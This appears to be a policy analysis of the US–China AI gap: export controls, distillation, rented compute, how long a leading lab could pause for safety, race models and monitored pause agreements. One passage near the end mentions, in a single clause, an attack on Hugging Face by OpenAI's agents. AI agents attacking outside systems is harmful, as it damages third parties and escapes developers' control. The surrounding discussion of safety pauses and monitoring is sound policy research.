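The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese developer would take first place on a major leaderboard. Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, but none had taken and held first place when the report last updated the prediction. Leading one leaderboard would not prove that China had closed the gap on the ECI.

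### Signs to watch

| Sign | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Moonshot releases Kimi K4 by March 2027 | It kept much of its foreign compute, so tight restriction is less likely |
| Moonshot has not released K4 by September 2027 | Tight restriction is more likely |
| Z.AI releases GLM-5.5 by the end of March 2027 | The delay stayed within Z.AI's own expectations, which fits leaky enforcement |
| Washington licenses most existing suppliers of rented compute | Little loss of own progress, and an average gap of about 6.4 months |
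| Washington refuses nearly all of them and stops most middlemen | An average gap of about 7.4 months, even if distillation continues |
| Google and Meta block distillation strictly by April 2027 | An average gap of about 7.3 months, even if compute still leaks |
| Huawei doubles its output in 2027 | Little change in 2027, but a smaller gap from 2028 |
| Nvidia resumes sales and Beijing allows imports | A trade deal is more likely, with an average gap of about 5.9 months |

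The licensing decisions will be the most useful early sign because they will come months before the models they affect. Moonshot has more at stake than most companies, since it reportedly got the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through foreign data centres. But the national gap depends on China's best model, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could limit the damage by taking the lead.

Huawei's output will matter later, because developers need time to install new chips and train models on them. If Huawei made another 750,000 H100 equivalents a year, the increase would replace about three quarters of the computing power Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026. American limits on memory or chipmaking equipment would make such an increase less likely.

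Release dates will be better evidence of which scenario is happening than the scores of individual models. A new flagship model's lag at release is usually shorter than the average lag, by about a month and a half in 2026. K4 would therefore be about 6 ECI points behind the best American model by mid-2027 under leaky enforcement and 7 points behind under tight restriction. Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model is about ten points wide, so it would be hard to tell the two scenarios apart from K4's score.

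Other companies' announcements are weaker evidence. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Both statements suggest a shortage of compute. But Tencent doesn't make China's best model, and slower cloud growth may mean Alibaba is saving chips for research.

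### Mistakes in attributing cause

A developer that releases a model late can lose less ground than the length of the delay. Suppose GLM-5.5 would have matched an American model from June 2026 if Z.AI had released it in November 2026, which would have put Z.AI five months behind. If Z.AI releases it unchanged in March 2027, it will be nine months behind. But if Z.AI uses the four extra months to improve the model until it matches an American one from September 2026, it will be six months behind, only one month more than if it had released in November.

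An evaluator could credit one restriction with the effect of several. The United States cracked down on chip smuggling about a year before the November rule on rented compute, and Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards in September. Under tight restriction, the gap averages 2.1 months more than it would have without these changes. Slowing followers' own progress would add about one month by itself, and so would limiting their copying. An evaluator who credited the rule with the whole increase would estimate about twice its actual effect.

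News coverage already mixes these causes. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) links the nine-month figure to export controls, Chinese chips and distillation, although DeepSeek's researchers estimated the effect of distillation alone.

Comparing Chinese developers with one another could help separate the causes. Moonshot depends heavily on foreign data centres, while Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. If Moonshot lost ground to Meituan from spring 2027, the rule on rented compute would be the most likely reason, provided the two companies relied on distillation to a similar degree. Models released before then can provide little evidence about the rule's effect, because their developers did most of the training without the rule in place.

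A forecast could go wrong by ignoring a slowdown by the leader. American developers may slow down for safety reasons or because of their own government, which interrupted Anthropic's work in June. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports the concern that such government measures help Chinese companies.

A slowdown of this kind can shrink the difference in ability while barely changing the gap in months. If American developers worked 20 percent more slowly from January 2027, the gap under leaky enforcement would still average 6.9 months, but the difference in ability would fall from about 8 ECI points to 6.5. The gap in months would hardly change because it depends partly on how fast American models improved before the slowdown. Chinese developers would also advance more slowly because they would have less to copy.

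In this scenario, China has come closer in ability because the leader slowed down. The gap in months would not show this, and an evaluator who looked only at the gap in points might conclude that the restrictions had failed. Forecasters should therefore track both measures and record how fast the best American models are improving.

Policymakers also can't infer from the current gap how long a lead would last if American companies chose to slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that this depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States. They count smuggled chips, distillation and returning researchers as American help. The catch-up model treats all compute as part of the follower's own progress, so answering their question would require separating the progress made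 with Chinese chips from the progress made with American ones.

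## How long a safety lead lasts

A leading developer that is five months ahead can't count on having five months for safety work, because the gap reflects how fast the leader moved in the past. If the leader pauses capability work to focus on safety, the time it has depends on how fast the follower catches up, which it does partly by copying models the leader has already built.

### How long a leader can pause

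In the simple model of catching up, the follower gains h + c × gap each month, where h is its own progress and c is its copying rate. The leader's progress normally offsets this gain. During a pause nothing does, so

monthly change in the gap = −(h + c × gap).

The follower gains quickly at first and then more slowly, because it has less and less left to copy. To find when it draws level, add h/c to the gap. This sum shrinks continuously at the rate c, from gap + h/c when the pause begins to h/c when the gap reaches zero. Anything that shrinks at the rate c takes (1/c) × ln(start/end) months to get from one value to the other, so the follower draws level after

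(1/c) × ln(1 + c × gap/h) months.

If the leader can also stop all copying when the pause begins, the follower has only its own progress and needs gap/h months. For three followers that are each five months behind:

| Follower | Own progress (h) | Copying rate (c) | Possible pause if copying continues | Possible pause if copying stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying follower | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.9 months | 10 months |
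| The same follower after replacing some copying with research | 0.65 | 0.07 | 6.2 months | 7.7 months |
| Self-reliant follower | 0.8 | 0.04 | 5.6 months | 6.3 months |

A restriction can therefore shorten how long the leader can pause, even if the gap stays the same. If a ban leads the copying follower to replace some of its copying with research, the gap can stay at five months, and an evaluator would conclude that the ban had no effect. But the leader could pause for only 6.2 months instead of 6.9.

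Chip restrictions have the opposite effect if they slow the follower's own research. Applying the formula to the forecast's scenarios for late 2027 gives:

| Scenario | Average gap | Possible pause |
|---|---|---|
| No new restrictions | 6.0 months | 9.2 months |
| Trade deal | 5.9 months | 7.5 months |
| Leaky enforcement | 6.8 months | 11.9 months |
| Tight restriction | 8.1 months | 18.6 months |

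Tight restriction widens the gap by about a third but doubles how long the leader could pause, because it halves the follower's own progress. A trade deal would hardly change the gap but would shorten the possible pause by nearly two months.

These figures depend on how much the follower copies, which nobody has measured well. A six-month gap is also consistent with the follower's own progress being 0.88 and its copying rate 0.02, in which case the leader could pause for 6.4 months without new restrictions before the follower caught up. If the gap were three months, as Raschka measured on a different index, a follower with a copying rate of 0.1 would catch up after 3.6 months.

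A cautious leader would restart before then. To keep a two-unit lead, it can pause for up to 3.6 months against the copying follower in the first table and up to 3.2 months against the self-reliant one.

A leader that pauses until its lead is gone needs a long time to rebuild it. After the restart, half of the five-month gap would return within 7 months against the copying follower and within 17 months against the self-reliant one. A leader that pauses early may therefore have little lead left when its models become more dangerous.

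### Secret models, stolen weights and domestic rivals

The leader can pause for longer if it keeps its best model unreleased. Suppose it has finished a model that is two units better than its best released one. The copying follower reaches the released model's level after 6.9 months, then needs another 4 months to gain the last two units with nothing to copy, so the leader can pause for 10.9 months. If the leader released the better model at the start of the pause, the follower could copy that too and would catch up after 8.8 months.

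Unreleased models can make up most of a lead. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one forum commenter estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was less than two months behind by release date in April 2026. The estimate rose to about six months when the commenter included Mythos, which Anthropic already had internally in February. The longer estimate assumes that Moonshot released its own model within weeks of finishing it.

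Theft could end the lead overnight. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead is illusory if China can steal model weights or copy secret methods, and that AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state. If the chance of theft were 3 percent a month, a leader would have a 19 percent chance of losing its lead during a 6.9-month pause. A leader might therefore do best to spend the first part of a pause on security.

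The nearest rival may also be in the same country. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only the leading American company pauses, a rival that is one month behind and progresses almost as fast as the leader did will catch up in about a month, whatever happens to Chinese companies. Chinese developers can also keep learning from the other American companies.

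The gap with China therefore limits the length of a pause only if all leading American companies pause together. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, but noted that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

### What China could do if America slowed down

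tilmanr and Schaeffer consider a future in which the United States and China reach no agreement but American companies slow down together. How far China could then catch up depends partly on American help. Besides smuggled chips, distillation and returning researchers, this includes espionage, practice problems that Chinese companies buy for reinforcement learning, and the use of American models as tools. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

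Some American help would continue during a slowdown. Distillation adds little once a follower has learned what it can from a frozen model, but smuggled chips remain useful for years, and Chinese engineers could keep using American models to write code. In the formula, this continuing help counts as part of the follower's own progress, so it matters more the longer the pause lasts.

If distillation accounts for 14 to 33 percent of the copying rate, stopping it at the start of a pause would lengthen the 9.2-month pause by 0.5 to 1.2 months, which is less than the emphasis on distillation suggests. The leader would gain more by stopping it well before the pause, because the gap would have time to grow.

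Americans who warn that China would overtake a paused United States sometimes also say that China has progressed by copying American models. *America First*, a Substack post, points out that these claims seem to conflict, since a country that only copies would stop advancing when the country it copies stopped. But a follower that copies a lot can still do some research of its own, so it will eventually overtake a leader that has stopped, though this may take a long time.

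Parrack's figures give a rough estimate of how long a leading company could pause. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack guesses that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The Chinese company's own progress would then be about 0.53 units a month. With a steady six-month gap, the American company could pause for 8.1 months, not far from the 9.2 months in the forecast.

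Parrack concludes that the United States can risk slowing down, because it has enough compute to rebuild a lead it had used up. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, also rejects the idea that China would win if the United States slowed down, arguing that it rests on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. Parrack's argument is more useful for planning because it has an easily identified weak point, which is that it fails if export controls stop working. Chip restrictions are therefore more valuable to a leader that plans to slow down than to one that doesn't.

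### A model in which the pause lasts a year

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives the same pause formula, then adds growing compute and AI systems that speed up research. The model covers a "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader, at full speed, gets through this period in 18 months.

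In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 12 months is an assumption of the model. Gan calculated that, for both to hold, the follower must initially get 81 percent of its progress by copying the leader and must close 10.6 percent of the gap each month. In an example from the group's forecast, copying accounts for 60 percent of the follower's progress. Chinese developers do enough original research that the lower share seems more likely, as does a catch-up time of eight or nine months.

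Gan also varied the follower's reliance on copying while keeping the gap at six months:

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying | Time to catch a paused leader |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months |

These results support the warning about restrictions that push a follower from copying the leader to developing independently. They also show how much chips matter, since a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in less time than the length of the gap.

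If a restriction weakens the follower and the follower can't respond, the leader gains time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by 25 percent lengthens the possible pause from 12 months to 13.5, and halving its copying rate lengthens it to about 15.

Gan then estimates how a pause would change the chance of a catastrophe. In the scenario, the chance is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and 18 percent if halving the copying rate allows a 15-month pause. The high starting risk comes from the AI Futures Project's example, so the differences between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

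Even the differences depend on what happens after the leader finishes. Gan's main case assumes that the first country to complete the takeoff also removes the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower continues its own takeoff, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety advances, the risk falls to 47 percent. A leader that makes only its own models safe may reduce the risk only slightly, so it has good reason to publish its safety research even if it keeps its other methods secret.

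A leader can also slow down instead of stopping, as long as it still progresses at least as fast as the follower does on its own. The leader could work at half speed indefinitely against the copying follower, although its lead would shrink towards zero. It would have to maintain at least four-fifths of its speed against the self-reliant follower.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan tested a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. Under this rule, the risk from the leader's own models fell from 75 percent to 65 percent, but the combined risk from both countries rose from 80 percent to 97 percent. The rule slowed the leader late in the takeoff, when models were most dangerous, which gave the less careful follower time to catch up.

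### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has used some of its lead to work on safety. On 30 November 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models act as their developers intend. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

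Six weeks is a large part of a lead over other American companies, but the delay slows AI progress by much less than that. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, so it can start the January run with better methods than it had in November.

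The effect on the gap with China is also likely to be small. If Anthropic's next model would have been the best in the world, the frontier might advance up to six weeks later than planned. If OpenAI or Google would have released a better one anyway, the gap won't change.

The extra safety work may matter more than the delay. A hundred people working for six weeks do nearly 12 person-years of work, and more if they stay in their new jobs. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway.

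Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimates that applying this wait throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation, the delay would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. A waiting period shortens the lead more than a single late training run does because it applies to every new model.

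Slowing down may sometimes delay a company less than these estimates imply. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If more careful work prevents such problems, a company gets back some of the time it spends on safety.

### Do leaders use a lead for safety?

The best-known model of this question is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

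Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can just win by choosing s − L, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

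s ≤ L/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of L/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster.

A restriction can change both the lead and enmity. If it raises the lead from 0.3 to 0.36 and nothing else changes, safety rises to 0.72. If it also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety falls to 0.48. In this model, a restriction makes the race more dangerous whenever it raises enmity by a larger percentage than it raises the lead.

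Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's abilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) showed that this isn't always true. In their model, a lead raises a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. Teams cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close, and stop doing so if they discover they are far apart. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

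Both models support wide gaps, but they assume the leader wants safety and gives it up only to win. A real company might use a longer lead to earn more money or save on computing. Anthropic's delay shows that a leader will use some of its lead for safety, though perhaps not much. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that companies had become more willing to slow down because better safeguards against distillation had left Chinese developers further behind. The timing fits, but Amodei gave other reasons, including faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

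Leaders also disagree with outside experts about how much time safety requires. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot from studying today's models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. A pause of eight or nine months would be too short by either estimate. The 19 months possible under tight restriction would fall within Amodei's range but still be too short by Lifland's estimate. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

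### Does denial make China less willing to agree?

Gan models an agreement in which both countries pause and pay for monitoring. Each would gain by secretly advancing, so the monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both to accept. The leader's main protection is the time the follower would need to catch up in secret, because the longer this takes, the less monitoring the agreement needs.

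The follower's catch-up time shrinks even if both countries comply with an agreement to pause, because each keeps acquiring chips. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months.

Access restrictions make this agreement easier to enforce because they slow cheating. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower Gan usually assumes. But restrictions also give the follower less reason to sign if the agreement only preserves its weak position. Gan first assumes that a race would give each country half of the control over the future. If the leader's share rises to 60 percent, and the agreement preserves that share, the agreement lasts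 3 months instead of 19.

The result changes if the leader offers better terms. If the race would still give the leader 60 percent but the agreement promises each country half, Gan's equations give an agreement that lasts about 17 months, because the follower now gains more from signing than from racing. Gan invented the values that the two countries place on these outcomes, so the exact durations mean little. But the comparison shows that it matters whether the leader will accept less than it would get by racing.

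Supporters of restriction can therefore treat it as a source of bargaining power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Lifland would instead pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would try to slow China down only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

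Amodei's approach has some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while the CoCom embargo was in force, so denying a rival technology doesn't rule out an agreement. But the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal, and each side could offer real cuts. If restrictions keep a follower well behind, it has less to offer and may want to catch up before it accepts limits.

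There is little evidence from AI. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although American chip controls had been in place for nearly four years. A hotline doesn't require either country to give up any capability, so it is weak evidence of whether China would accept a pause. In November, China's government threatened countermeasures over the rule on rented compute.

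Denying China chips probably makes it, by itself, somewhat less willing to accept limits. An offer to lift the restrictions could outweigh that effect, but only if China expects the United States to keep its word. Chatham House calls recent American chip policy inconsistent and says it leaves even America's partners unsure how to plan. China has at least as much reason to doubt that a promise of chips would last.

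Chips are also a risky concession, because they speed up the follower's own progress and shorten the time it would need to catch up in secret. Under Plan A, an agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, inspectors would count each country's chips, and developers could train models only in data centres that the inspectors audit. The United States could then sell China chips for those data centres with less risk than on the open market, provided the inspectors could detect an illicit training run within a few months.
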